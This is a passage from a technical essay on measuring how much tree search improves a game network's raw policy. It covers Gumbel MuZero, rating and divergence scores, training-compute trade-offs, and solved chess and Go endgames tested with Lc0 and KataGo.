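The action with the highest g(a) + log P(a) is the one the raw policy would have played with these random numbers, and it is always among the candidates. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the choice only to an action whose value is at least as high. The new choice is therefore never worse than the raw policy's sample for any draw of the random numbers, so it is not worse on average. This proof requires using the same numbers in the first and third steps.

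In the counterexample, two actions sampled without replacement include the good one with probability 0.49. If σ gives the value enough weight, the agent then takes the good action, so its score is about 0.49 instead of 0.

When the budget allows several visits per candidate, the method uses *Sequential Halving*. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it divides the budget into four equal phases. Each candidate gets about three visits in the first phase, the better half advances after each phase, and the last two get about 25 visits each in the final phase. AlphaZero's selection rule comes from a problem in which the result of every trial counts, as it does for a gambler who pays for each pull of a slot machine. At the root of a search, only the final choice counts, so the program can spend visits on moves it will reject.

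The two finalists end with equal visit counts, so an observer can no longer use the counts to tell which move the search prefers. The program plays the surviving move directly instead of sampling from the visit counts (*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, 2026). To get a full set of probabilities, Danihelka and colleagues use the exponential formula. For unvisited moves, they substitute an estimate of the raw policy's average value, so that the search counts neither for nor against them.

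In 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ordinary version failed with 4 or fewer, and the Gumbel version again learned with 2. On full-size Go with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version did at least as well as the ordinary one. Every agent in the 9×9 tests used 800 simulations during evaluation, so the differences come from what the networks had learned and do not directly measure how much each search adds to a given network.

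The guarantee also doesn't set a minimum size for the improvement. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of these algorithms on board games and Atari, points out that more simulations can still help the Gumbel version, especially when good play depends on looking further ahead. Two simulations are enough to compare two moves but too few to follow a combination several moves deep.

### Weighting values by their reliability

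The Gumbel search uses one η for all the moves in a position. Its σ multiplies every value by 50 plus the highest visit count of any move (times a constant), so trust in all the values grows together, even though the search may have visited one move 60 times and another once. Oren and colleagues give each move its own η:

new probability ∝ prior × exp(advantage / η(s, a)), with η(s, a) = β × (1 + σ²(s, a) / τ²)

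The *advantage* is the move's value minus the raw policy's average value. Here σ² is the estimated variance of the error in that advantage, β sets the overall penalty for leaving the prior, and τ² (unrelated to the temperature) is the expected variance among true advantages. When a move's value is very uncertain, η is large and the move keeps roughly its raw-policy weight. In the three-move example, the advantages are −0.08, 0.22 and −0.18. If η is 0.1 for every move, B gets 0.90 as before. If B's value is less certain and its η is 0.2, B gets 0.76.

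"Optimal" in the title is relative to a stated objective. The derivation assumes that errors are unbiased, bell-shaped and independent between moves, and it replaces each uncertain advantage with its average to keep the solution simple. Inside a tree search, the method takes the variance of each value to be inversely proportional to its visit count. The paper gives a reason to doubt this assumption. A move often has many visits partly because its early estimates were too high, and that bias shrinks more slowly than the formula implies. In a test on small grid worlds with biased evaluations, the new rule still did best, but by a smaller margin than when the errors matched its assumptions.

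The experiment most relevant to the measured gap compares several searches on the same fixed networks. Oren and colleagues took a single checkpoint from Gumbel AlphaZero training and ran it with AlphaZero's original selection rule, the standard Gumbel search and the Gumbel search with the new rule. They tested each search with and without an additional network output that predicts every move's value before the search tries it. The six programs played each other at 9×9 Go and chess from a fixed set of openings, with each program playing both colors in every pairing, at budgets of 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations.

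The new rule with the additional output was the strongest at every budget in both games. Without that output, it matched or beat the standard Gumbel search at most budgets, but not at 8 and 24. AlphaZero's original rule was the weakest almost everywhere, although it gained much more from the additional output than the standard Gumbel search did. The authors tuned the new rule at 64 simulations on 9×9 Go and used the same settings throughout, so they advise against using these results to rank the searches at any particular budget.

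All six programs used the same weights, so their differences in strength came from the search and from which of the network's outputs it used. An observer could pair the same raw policy with any of these searches and measure a different gap each time. The additional output also complicates the comparison, because it contains learned information that neither the raw policy nor the ordinary value estimate provides.

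Oren and colleagues also trained separate agents on 9×9 Go with each search, using 64 simulations. After 34 million frames of training, the new rule led the standard one by 107.8 Elo points, averaged over five runs, and by 277 with the additional output. These figures are larger, but they combine the effect of a better search with the effect of the better network it trained. Measuring a gap therefore requires the fixed-network design, which separates the two effects.

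### Settings for a fair measurement

A program that generates training games deliberately plays some moves other than the ones it rates best. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that training would cover unusual moves. AlphaZero used the same weight, according to settings from its pseudocode that a user posted in *Alphazero news*, a thread on the TalkChess forum. This noise has to be off during a measurement, because it makes the search start from a different policy than the network's own. If it all fell on move C in the three-move example, the priors would become 0.45, 0.225 and 0.325, and the search would try C in its second simulation instead of its 24th. For the same reason, Danihelka and colleagues set the Gumbel noise to zero when they evaluated their agents at Go, though they found that leaving it on did no harm there.

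The observer also needs one rule for turning probabilities into an action, and it should be the same before and after search. Take the visit counts after eight simulations, 3, 5 and 0, and score each choice with the example's value estimates:

| Raw policy | After search | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable move (0.10) | Most visited move (0.40) | 0.30 |
| Sampled (0.18) | Sampled at τ = 1 (0.29) | 0.11 |
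| Sampled (0.18) | Most visited move (0.40) | 0.22 |

Part of the difference in the last row comes from no longer sampling. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero sampled at τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each game and then played the most visited move. In evaluation games it always played the most visited move. The rule must also cover ties, which occur in the three-move example after four and six simulations.

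Both versions of the agent should receive identical inputs. AlphaGo Zero's network received the color to play and the stones from the current position and the seven before it, since the rules of Go forbid some repetitions. If the observer gives the search this full history but tests the raw policy on the current board alone, some of the difference between their choices will come from the missing history. AlphaGo Zero's search also rotated or reflected each new position at random before running the network. A network may respond slightly differently to a rotated board, so the observer should fix one orientation for both versions or average over all eight.

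Repeating the measurement should give the same result. AlphaGo Zero's search ran several simulations in parallel, and their timing can affect which positions the search visits. It also kept the relevant part of its tree from one move to the next, so a search late in a game started with visits from earlier searches. A measurement is better run one simulation at a time from an empty tree. The budget should be set in simulations rather than seconds, because a faster computer fits more simulations into the same time. The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and its raw network depends on the hardware used, since the search was given five seconds per move. If some randomness remains, the observer can repeat the measurement with different seeds and report the spread.

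Finally, the gap should be measured at more than one search budget, because it can change with the budget. In the three-move example, the gap is zero at three simulations and positive at five for the same network and position. The benefit of a larger budget also varies by task. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, reports tests of single networks at several budgets, in which longer searches helped far more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man. Plotting the gap against the budget shows whether it is still growing at the largest budget tested. If it is, the reference is still improving, and the raw policy's shortfall is probably larger than the measured gap.

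### Why training need not close the gap

Training moves the raw policy toward the search's choices, and for a single position with fixed values the two would eventually converge. If the network learned the probabilities 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01 exactly and the search then applied the exponential formula again, the result would be about 0.005 for A and 0.995 for B. After a few more rounds, the search would barely change the probabilities.

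In a real program the values change during training. A better policy leads the simulations into more relevant continuations, and a better value estimate makes the evaluation of the resulting positions more accurate. Both make the search stronger, so the target also improves as the network approaches it. The network must also fit millions of positions with one set of weights, and it may lack the capacity to store an answer that takes a long calculation to find.

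The MuZero paper trained a network on Ms. Pac-Man with 50 simulations per search. Throughout training, it tested the network both with search and by playing the raw policy's most probable action. Both versions improved, but the gap between them remained clearly visible. A gap that stays the same size therefore doesn't mean the network has stopped learning. In the Hex experiments, the gap shrank during training, but search still added 171 Elo points at the end.

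AlphaGo Zero's training selected networks only by their play with search. A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games in which both used 1,600 simulations per move. A design change can also help the search without helping the policy. When Silver and colleagues merged separate policy and value networks into one, the merged network was slightly less accurate at predicting the moves of human professionals, but the program with search gained about 600 Elo points.

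## Scoring the gap

After running the same network with and without search on a set of positions, an observer needs a way to score the difference. The choice of score can change how large the gap appears, and even whether search appears to have helped. The scores that take the least computation compare moves or probabilities directly. Others use the values of the moves, the results of games, or the amount of extra training that would produce the same improvement.

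### Changed moves and changed probabilities

The simplest score is the share of positions in which search changes the preferred move:

change rate = positions where the most probable move differs / all positions

In the three-move example, the raw policy's top move is A and the search-improved policy's top move is B, so the position counts as one change. The change rate requires no value estimates or extra games, but it gives a switch between two equally good moves the same weight as a switch that avoids a loss.

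A count of matching moves can hide a large difference in playing strength. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks on positions evaluated by the engine Stockfish. One network learned to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. Another learned to predict the value of a position, and played the move that led to the best one. The two picked Stockfish's top move at almost the same rate, in 56.7% and 58.5% of test positions. But in a tournament between networks of these two kinds, the value predictor finished 257 rating points ahead.

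Higher agreement can even accompany weaker play. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, on human games. It predicted professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, while the self-taught network did so in 49.0%, yet the self-taught program played much better.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence also picks up changes that leave the top move in place. With π(a) for the search's probability of a move and P(a) for the raw policy's, it is:

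KL(search ‖ raw) = sum over all moves of π(a) × log(π(a) / P(a))

The result is zero only if the two policies are identical. In the three-move example, the exponential formula changed the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01. The divergence is 0.81 nats, mainly because B's probability triples. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 1.10 nats. If the observer uses the visit shares after eight simulations, the first figure is 0.28 nats and the second is infinite because C has no visits. A report of the divergence should therefore state its direction and the method that produced the search's probabilities.

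AlphaGo Zero's training loss includes the cross-entropy, which is similar to the divergence but not a substitute for it, because it equals the divergence plus a term for how spread out the search's own probabilities are. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.15 nats, and 0.34 of that would remain even if the network copied the search perfectly.

Divergence also doesn't measure how much a change in move probabilities affects the result of the game. Ruoss and colleagues describe a position where their network could force mate in three moves or in five and gave both the highest possible value. A search that moved all the probability from one to the other would produce a large divergence without changing the result. The result can also change when the divergence is small. If search changes the probabilities of two moves from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats.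 But if the first move loses and the second wins, a player that always takes the most probable move goes from a loss to a win.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. They also measured each network's loss on positions that a game solver had solved. That loss was a poor predictor of how playing strength grew with network size, for both the policy and the value estimate.

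### The same choices under different true values

Value brings in the stakes. The gap is the difference between the average value of the search's choice and that of the raw policy's choice:

gap in value = sum of π(a) × v(a) − sum of P(a) × v(a)

Search raises the expected value from 0.18 to about 0.37 according to the agent's own value estimates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0. But if the true values are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, the network underrates A and overrates B, and search lowers the true expected value from 0.21 to about 0.12. The table shows scores for the same choices under both assumptions.

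| Score | If the estimates are right | If the true values are 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred move changes | Yes | Yes |
| KL(search ‖ raw) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gap by the agent's estimates | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Gap in true value | +0.19 | −0.09 |

Only the last row differs between the two columns. The priors, value estimates and search choices are the same in both, so any score the observer computes from them alone will be the same whether search improved the choice or made it worse. To tell the two cases apart, the observer needs information from outside the agent, such as exact values in a solved game, game results, or a stronger program's evaluations.

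### Grading by an outside engine

Chess researchers already use strong engines to grade human players. The basic score is the value that a player gives away per move:

average loss = average of (engine's value for its best move − engine's value for the move played)

Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko compared world chess champions in this way in 2006. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth later used engine values to model how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each move, and converted the fitted skill into a rating. Both methods need only a record of the player's moves. They also keep the player's blind spots out of the reference, unlike a search guided by the agent's own network.

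But the engine also makes errors and has a limited search budget. Ruoss and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish 16 that both took about 1.5 seconds per position. The version that spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move had a tournament rating of 2,711, while the one that divided its time freely had a rating of 2,935. The weaker version supplied the values for the training data, but Lc0 with 400 simulations per move was rated higher, at 2,858. If that version graded Lc0's games, it would probably count some of Lc0's better moves as mistakes. An engine-based score is most reliable for players well below the engine's own level.

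The unit matters as well. Engines usually report values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues convert into a chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

By this formula, losing a pawn's worth of value in an equal position lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 41%. For a player who is ten pawns ahead, the same loss lowers the chance by about one percentage point. An average in centipawns therefore exaggerates the effect of careless play in games that are already won.

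An observer with access to the agent can grade its raw policy and its search-improved policy with the same outside engine. The gap is the raw policy's average loss minus the search-improved policy's average loss, so it is negative if search makes play worse by the engine's standard.

### Difference in playing strength

Games between players provide a yardstick that needs no engine. The Elo system assigns ratings so that the difference between them predicts the result:

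expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten. Neumann and Gros explain that the formula amounts to giving each player a strength and dividing it by the sum of both players' strengths to get the expected score. A player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength.

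AlphaGo Zero's 2017 ratings were 3,055 for the raw network and 5,185 with search. By the formula, the difference of 2,130 points gives odds of about 211,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. At those odds, the two versions would have to play about two million games for the raw network to win ten.

Measuring ratings this far apart requires opponents of intermediate strength. Silver and colleagues computed these ratings from a tournament that also included three earlier versions of AlphaGo. The table arranges the five players as a chain.

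| Stronger player | Weaker player | Difference | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Raw network | 89 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 3% |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 0.2% |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 327 | 13% |

The chain is a simplification, because the rating program fits all the results together, but it shows where the uncertainty is likely to be. A separate match with longer thinking times provides a direct check on the top link. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which corresponds to 363 points, close to the 327 from the tournament. Over half of the total comes from the link between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, where the weaker program should win only about one game in 630.

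Very one-sided matches are a poor measure of how much stronger the winner is. An earlier, smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A player 600 Elo points stronger would win 100 games in a row about 4% of the time, and any larger difference fits the result better. Neumann and Gros had the same problem when they rated Connect Four agents only by games against a perfect player. Several agents never won, so their ratings were minus infinity.

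The researchers built the missing opponents by adding varying amounts of randomness to the perfect solver's choices, which gave players at every level from random to perfect. With these players included, playing strength grew with network size at almost the same rate as in the original ratings. To score the gap between raw and search-improved play, an observer could fill the range between the two with versions of the same network that use intermediate search budgets.

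A chain of opponents works only if strength is transitive, meaning that results between neighbors predict results between players far apart. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so ratings there are meaningless. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) checked this assumption for AlphaZero agents playing Hex. Jones first rated 2,800 snapshots by playing them all against each other, then played 64,000 games between each snapshot and a single top-rated agent. Both methods showed strength growing in the same pattern, but the estimated gain from ten times the training computation was 510 points by the first method and 600 by the second. The second method's ratings were also noisier.

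A chain made entirely from one family of programs can also inflate ratings. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. They attribute this to "self-play bias".

Ratings also depend on the opponents. With 100 searches per move, Braun's chess program was rated 2,328 against one setting of Stockfish and 2,456 against a stronger one, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The largest network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,299 on the chess site Lichess against mostly other programs, and 2,895 against humans. The researchers suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

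Comparisons across games are even less safe. In Jones's experiments, about 2,000 points separated random play from perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points is larger than that entire range because Go leaves so much room for differences in skill. The larger gap doesn't mean that AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays Go worse than a random player plays Hex.

Finally, a rating reduces whole games to one number, so it cannot show whether the raw policy makes many small errors or a few decisive ones. An observer needs to know this to judge a single odd move.

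### Policy alone, value alone and full search

The difference between raw and search-improved play comes from both using the value estimate and looking many moves ahead. Ruoss and colleagues partly separated these effects by testing three versions each of AlphaZero and Lc0, which used the raw policy alone, the value estimate alone, or a full search of 400 simulations.

| Program and score | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
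|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, rating | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Lc0, rating | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Lc0, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The ratings come from a tournament with 400 games per pairing, and their margins of error are at most 25 points. Each of the 10,000 puzzles required the complete winning sequence of moves.

The value-only version runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move that the network rates worst for the opponent. It ignores the raw policy, yet it beat the policy-only version by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Lc0. These networks therefore contain knowledge about which moves are good that their raw policies do not use, as in the mate-in-two position.

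To use this extra knowledge, the value-only version has to run the network about 30 times, once for each legal move in a typical chess position, and it needs the rules of chess to produce each new position. Another experiment by Ruoss and colleagues suggests that producing those positions is not the main source of the advantage. They trained three networks on equal amounts of data: one to imitate Stockfish's best move, one to value positions, and one to value a move given only the current position. The two value networks finished 264 and 252 points above the imitator, and the 12-point gap between them is within the margin of error, even though the network that valued moves was never given the positions they led to.

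One possible reason is that an imitator learns only which move is best, not how bad the others are. This explanation fits AlphaZero less well because its raw policy learns from the search's probabilities for all moves.

The share of the gap that one-move lookahead closes depends on the score used. By rating, the value-only version closes 31% of the gap between policy and full search for AlphaZero and 22% for Lc0. By puzzles solved, it closes about two thirds for both. The puzzle results suggest that most of the benefit of search comes from looking one move ahead, while the ratings suggest that most of it requires deeper search.

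Comparing thinking time would be misleading here. Lc0's value-only version took about as long per move as its full search (117 milliseconds against 116) because the test evaluated the value-only positions one at a time. Counting network evaluations is fairer, and by that measure the value-only version used about 30 and the full search about 400.

An observer should expect a player that acts on AlphaZero's raw policy to play at the 1,777 level, even though the same network contains enough knowledge to play at 1,992.

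### The training that would buy the same gain

The gap can also be expressed as a cost. Let R(C, n) be the rating of an agent that used C units of computation in training and runs n simulations per move. The *training multiple* is the number k for which

R(k × C, no search) = R(C, n)

In words, a raw policy with k times the training would play as well as the current network does with search.

Jones measured this exchange in Hex, with about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, Jones tested snapshots of the models with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For every tenfold increase in training computation, an agent needed about 15 times less computation during play to reach the same rating. The exchange continued down to a tree with a single node, which contains only the current position, so the move comes from the raw policy. If this rate holds throughout, a search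 of n nodes is worth k times the training, where k is about n^0.85. A search of 15 nodes is then worth 10 times the training, and a search of 64 nodes about 34 times.

Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training, since a search has to find a good move for only one position. Training amortizes that work, so it has to improve the network's answers for all the positions it may meet.

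In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiments for the research organization Epoch AI and found that the rate at which search replaces training is not constant. It took about 40 times more search to replace 10 times the training for weak agents, but only about 13 times more search to replace 40 times the training for strong ones. In their fitted model, larger networks alone could not get closer than about 500 points to perfect play, so no finite multiple of training could match an agent that used search to pass that limit.

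The training computation needed to gain a rating point also varies between games. Jones found that ten times the computation added about 500 points in Hex. The results of Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago imply a gain of only about 220, so gaining 500 points in those games would take nearly 190 times the computation. Neumann and Gros don't know why the rates differ, but suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks may be the reason. A training multiple therefore applies to a particular game and family of networks, and measuring it requires training several agents.

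Newer estimates mostly concern language models, which can use extra computation to reason at greater length before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on both Hex studies to estimate that ten times more computation per answer often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more initial training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One model needed 1.6 million tokens, or pieces of text, to match the score that a larger model, trained with ten times the computation, reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to Jones's figure for Hex.

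Estimates for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, are less settled. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses a comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on published charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In those charts, 100 times more computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord calculated that the same gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The article presents this result cautiously because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the computation axis.

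Search can also replace nearly all training in some tasks. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports that a small image generator with enough search can outperform a larger one without search. Enough search produced reasonable images even without a trained generator, much as an agent with a random network can play perfect tic-tac-toe by searching exhaustively.

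## Checking the gap against perfect play

On solved positions, an observer can count the raw policy's mistakes and those that remain after search. These two counts give the recovered share, which is the fraction of the raw policy's shortfall that search removes.

Haque and colleagues collected these counts for nine types of chess endgame with three or four pieces. They used every legal position in which some moves lead to a better result than others, about 20.7 million positions. A move was a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A slower win still counted as correct. They tested two Lc0 networks from the same training run. The weak one had received 60 updates after starting from random play, and the strong one was the best that the run had produced by May 2021. The table adds up the mistakes over all nine endgames, using the larger budgets from a longer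 version of the study.

| Simulations per move | Strong network's mistakes | Recovered share | Weak network's mistakes | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 47,586 | – | 2,062,448 | – |
| 400 | 714 | 98.5% | 171,949 | 91.7% |
| 800 | 249 | 99.5% | 115,659 | 94.4% |
| 1,600 | 89 | 99.8% | 79,991 | 96.1% |

For the strong network, the gap measured at 400 simulations accounts for almost all of its shortfall from perfect play. An observer who had no database and treated the searched move as correct would have missed at most 714 of the strong network's mistakes, but up to 171,949 of the weak network's.

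The same observer could also make the opposite error, recording a mistake where the raw policy was right and search was wrong. The totals limit how often this can happen. Even if search introduced all 714 of the mistakes that remained for the strong network, the raw policy's choice would be the mistake in 98.5% of the positions where only one of the two choices was wrong. The same calculation gives 92% for the weak network.

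A larger search budget helped the strong network more. Going from 400 to 1,600 simulations per move cut the strong network's remaining mistakes to an eighth of what they were, and the weak network's to about half. Even with 1,600 simulations per move, the weak network made more mistakes than the strong network made with no search.

The recovered share fell as the number of pieces in the endgame rose. Haque and colleagues also tested the strong network on a 1% sample of positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. The raw policy chose wrongly in 1.86% of these five-piece positions, compared with 0.23% of the four-piece positions and 0.009% of the three-piece ones. With 400 simulations, the recovered share was 95.4% for five pieces, 98.5% for four and 100% for three. Most chess positions have many more pieces, so the same search would probably recover less of the shortfall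 in an ordinary game. The tests also weight all legal positions equally, including many that almost never occur in real games.

The shortfall also depends on the network and its settings. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested a later version of Lc0, set to a rating of 2,850 to match Stockfish. In endgames with a queen on each side, Lc0's raw policy made mistakes in 0.96% of positions, about six times the rate that Haque and colleagues found for their strong network.

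Sadmine and colleagues also compared Lc0 with Stockfish, which uses a much smaller network and a different kind of search. They tested both programs on four sets of endgame positions where the two had differed clearly without search, this time letting each examine up to 400 positions per move. Both programs made far fewer mistakes, and the difference between them narrowed. Comparing only their play with search would therefore underestimate how differently the two networks choose moves on their own.

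### Harder problems and a weaker network

The recovered share can be much lower than in these chess endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on 22 endgame problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and builds on AlphaZero's method. In each problem, most of the board is settled and only a few small battles remain. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, but often only one or two moves keep the win. An exact solver can find these moves by analyzing each battle separately and combining the results.

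Husna and Müller ran a strong and a weak network on each problem, with no search and with 100 visits, and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested both networks on 126 positions reached by playing out some of the problems perfectly. These positions are easier because they have fewer points left to contest and often several winning moves.

| Positions | Network | Correct, raw | Correct, 100 visits | Recovered share |
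|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | Strong | 58.2% | 73.6% | 37% |
| 22 original problems | Weak | 40.0% | 43.6% | 6% |
| 126 played-out positions | Strong | 94.3% | 98.3% | 69% |
| 126 played-out positions | Weak | 78.4% | 84.0% | 26% |

If a smaller gap is taken as a sign of greater competence, the measured gap ranks the two networks in the wrong order on the original problems. The weak network was 60 percentage points short of perfect play and the strong one about 42, but search improved the weak network by only 3.6 points and the strong one by 15.4.

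The reason is probably the same as on the large Nim boards, where a search guided by a poor network could do little to correct the network's mistakes. The weak network also had the lower recovered share in chess, although the difference there was much smaller. The exact 6% figure is uncertain because it comes from only four additional correct answers in 110 attempts.

The chess and Go tests differ in too many ways, including search budget, to compare directly. But the tests on the two sets of Go positions used the same networks and budget, and the recovered share was much higher on the easier set. A share measured on easy solved positions may therefore greatly overstate the share on the hard positions an observer cares about.

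With the shares measured here, a gap of 5 percentage points could mean a shortfall of just over 5 points (at 98.5%), about 14 (at 37%) or more than 80 (at 6%).

More search did not solve the problem. Husna and Müller doubled the budget ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network's success rate on the original problems rose steadily but reached only about 60%, roughly what the strong network achieved with no search. The strong network improved at first and then got worse as the budget grew. The largest search is therefore not always the best reference. But the gap measured at each budget is a lower bound on the shortfall from perfect play, so with true scores and enough data, an observer can use the largest gap.

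The recovered share also depends on what counts as a perfect move. In 125 of the played-out positions, combinatorial game theory identifies best moves, which improve the position at least as much as any alternative, though other moves may still win the game. The strong raw policy found a winning move in 92.6% of these positions, and search with 100 visits raised this to 97.6%, a recovered share of 67%. The raw policy found a best move in 82.4%, and the same search raised this to only 85.0%, a recovered share of 15%. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo is geared more towards finding any win than towards small differences between moves. If so, search mainly corrects mistakes that could lose the game, and an observer who assumed that KataGo's goal was to find the best move would underestimate its competence at winning.

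A small error rate per move can still lose a noticeable share of games, because a player has to avoid mistakes on every later move to keep a win. In the single-move test, the strong network chose a correct move in 98.3% of the played-out positions with only 100 visits. When it played on from the same positions against the exact solver, using 500 visits, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

### Mistakes that search corrects, repeats or introduces

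The totals do not show what happened in any one position, so the table lists five chess endgames from Haque and colleagues. In each, the player to move can force a win. The distance to mate is in plies, where one ply is a move by one player.

| Endgame | Plies to mate | Raw policy | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations | Search settles on a win after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen check | 5 | Draws | Wins | Wins | A few simulations |
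| Pawn against rook | 59 | Draws | Draws | Draws | About 12,000 |
| Queen against queen | 23 | Wins | Draws | Wins | Between 400 and 800 |
| Pawn advance | 33 | Wins | Draws | Draws | About 2,700 |
| Queen and rook against queen | 43 | Wins | Draws | Draws | About 80,000 |

The queen check is an example of the most common kind of disagreement, in which the raw policy is wrong and search corrects it. The exploration term in the search's selection rule favored the drawing check throughout, but the winning check's much higher value estimate outweighed that term almost immediately.

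In the endgame with a pawn against a rook, both the raw policy and search were wrong. White's pawn is one step from becoming a queen, but Black's rook is giving check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5, while c3 only draws. The network favored the drawing move in both of its outputs:

| King move | Result | Raw probability | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | Draw | 0.323 | 0.914 |
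| d3 | Win | 0.284 | 0.850 |
| d5 | Win | 0.278 | 0.386 |

The move with the highest probability also had the highest value estimate, so the search kept it through the early simulations. The average value of the king move to d3 caught up only after about 6,000 simulations, and the search switched to it at about 12,000. At 1,600 simulations, the measured gap for this position was zero, even though the raw policy's move gave up a win.

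Even a very large search budget may not reveal such a mistake. In one of the Go problems, Husna and Müller ran KataGo for more than 200,000 visits without finding the only winning move. KataGo searched that move more for a while, then abandoned it, and after 25,600 visits it searched a losing move almost exclusively. It estimated White's chance of winning at less than 40% for every move it considered, although White had a forced win.

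In the last three endgames of the table, the raw policy chose correctly and search replaced its choice with a mistake. The clearest example is the endgame with a queen and rook against a queen. The raw policy chose a winning rook move, which also had the highest value estimate, and search favored the same move for the first 36 simulations. Search then switched to a drawing king move, later switched to a different drawing move, and did not settle on a win until after 80,187 simulations. The misleading estimates came from positions deeper in the tree, so an observer could not have predicted this failure from the estimates one move ahead.

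Cases where search replaces a correct move with a mistake are rare, but they matter more as the search budget grows. Haque and colleagues list 19 four-piece positions where the strong network's raw policy was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. This is a tiny fraction of 20.7 million positions, but only 89 mistakes remained at 1,600 simulations, so search introduced at least a fifth of them. The five-piece sample contained 27 such cases in only about 830,000 positions.

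In each of the chess examples, search eventually found a winning move, so the measured gap would equal the shortfall with a large enough search budget. But in one of the Go problems, KataGo began to choose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one when a longer search lowered the winning move's value. KataGo's estimates were high for losing moves too, and Husna and Müller conclude that it could not distinguish them from winning moves. When the estimates are this poor, a correct answer at one budget may be partly luck.

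### Where the mistakes occur

Haque and colleagues tested whether a raw network makes most of its mistakes in positions that require looking many moves ahead. They grouped positions by *decision depth*. For a winning position, this is the number of plies to checkmate if both sides play perfectly. For a drawn position, it is the longest such distance after a losing move.

The strong raw policy made mistakes at shallow depths as well as deep ones. The number of positions at a given depth predicted its error rate better than the depth itself did. It made mistakes more often at depths with few positions, even when the win was only a few moves away. This pattern would be unexpected from a player that simply looks too few moves ahead. A natural explanation is that the network had less practice with rare types of position, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often each depth appeared in the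 training games.

In the longest win in the five-piece endgame, perfect play takes 131 plies to reach checkmate, yet the raw policy gave its highest probability to a winning move, which also had the highest value estimate. The queen check that the raw policy got wrong was only five plies from mate. Distance to the end of the game is therefore a poor measure of how hard a position is for a network without search.

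Search changed this pattern. In endgames with a queen against a rook, 400 simulations corrected every mistake at shallow depths, and mistakes remained only at greater depths, both common and rare. Among the deeper positions, the error rate had no simple relation to depth. In two of the other endgames, queen against queen and pawn against queen, Haque and colleagues found that some shallow mistakes remained after search.

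The same measured gap can mean different things in different positions. If a chess network and its search agree on a move near the end of the game, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the move is correct. Earlier in the game, the search may be relying on the same inaccurate estimates as the raw policy, so agreement is weaker evidence.

Human judgments of difficulty are also an unreliable guide. In endgames where the weaker side has a single pawn left, human players rarely miss a chance to capture it. Sadmine and colleagues studied winning positions with a queen and rook against a pawn. The pawn was under attack in 57.5% of the positions that Stockfish's network played correctly without search, but in 87% of those where it made a mistake. An observer who judged the network by human standards would expect few mistakes when the pawn was under attack and might look for a motive behind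 the ones it made.

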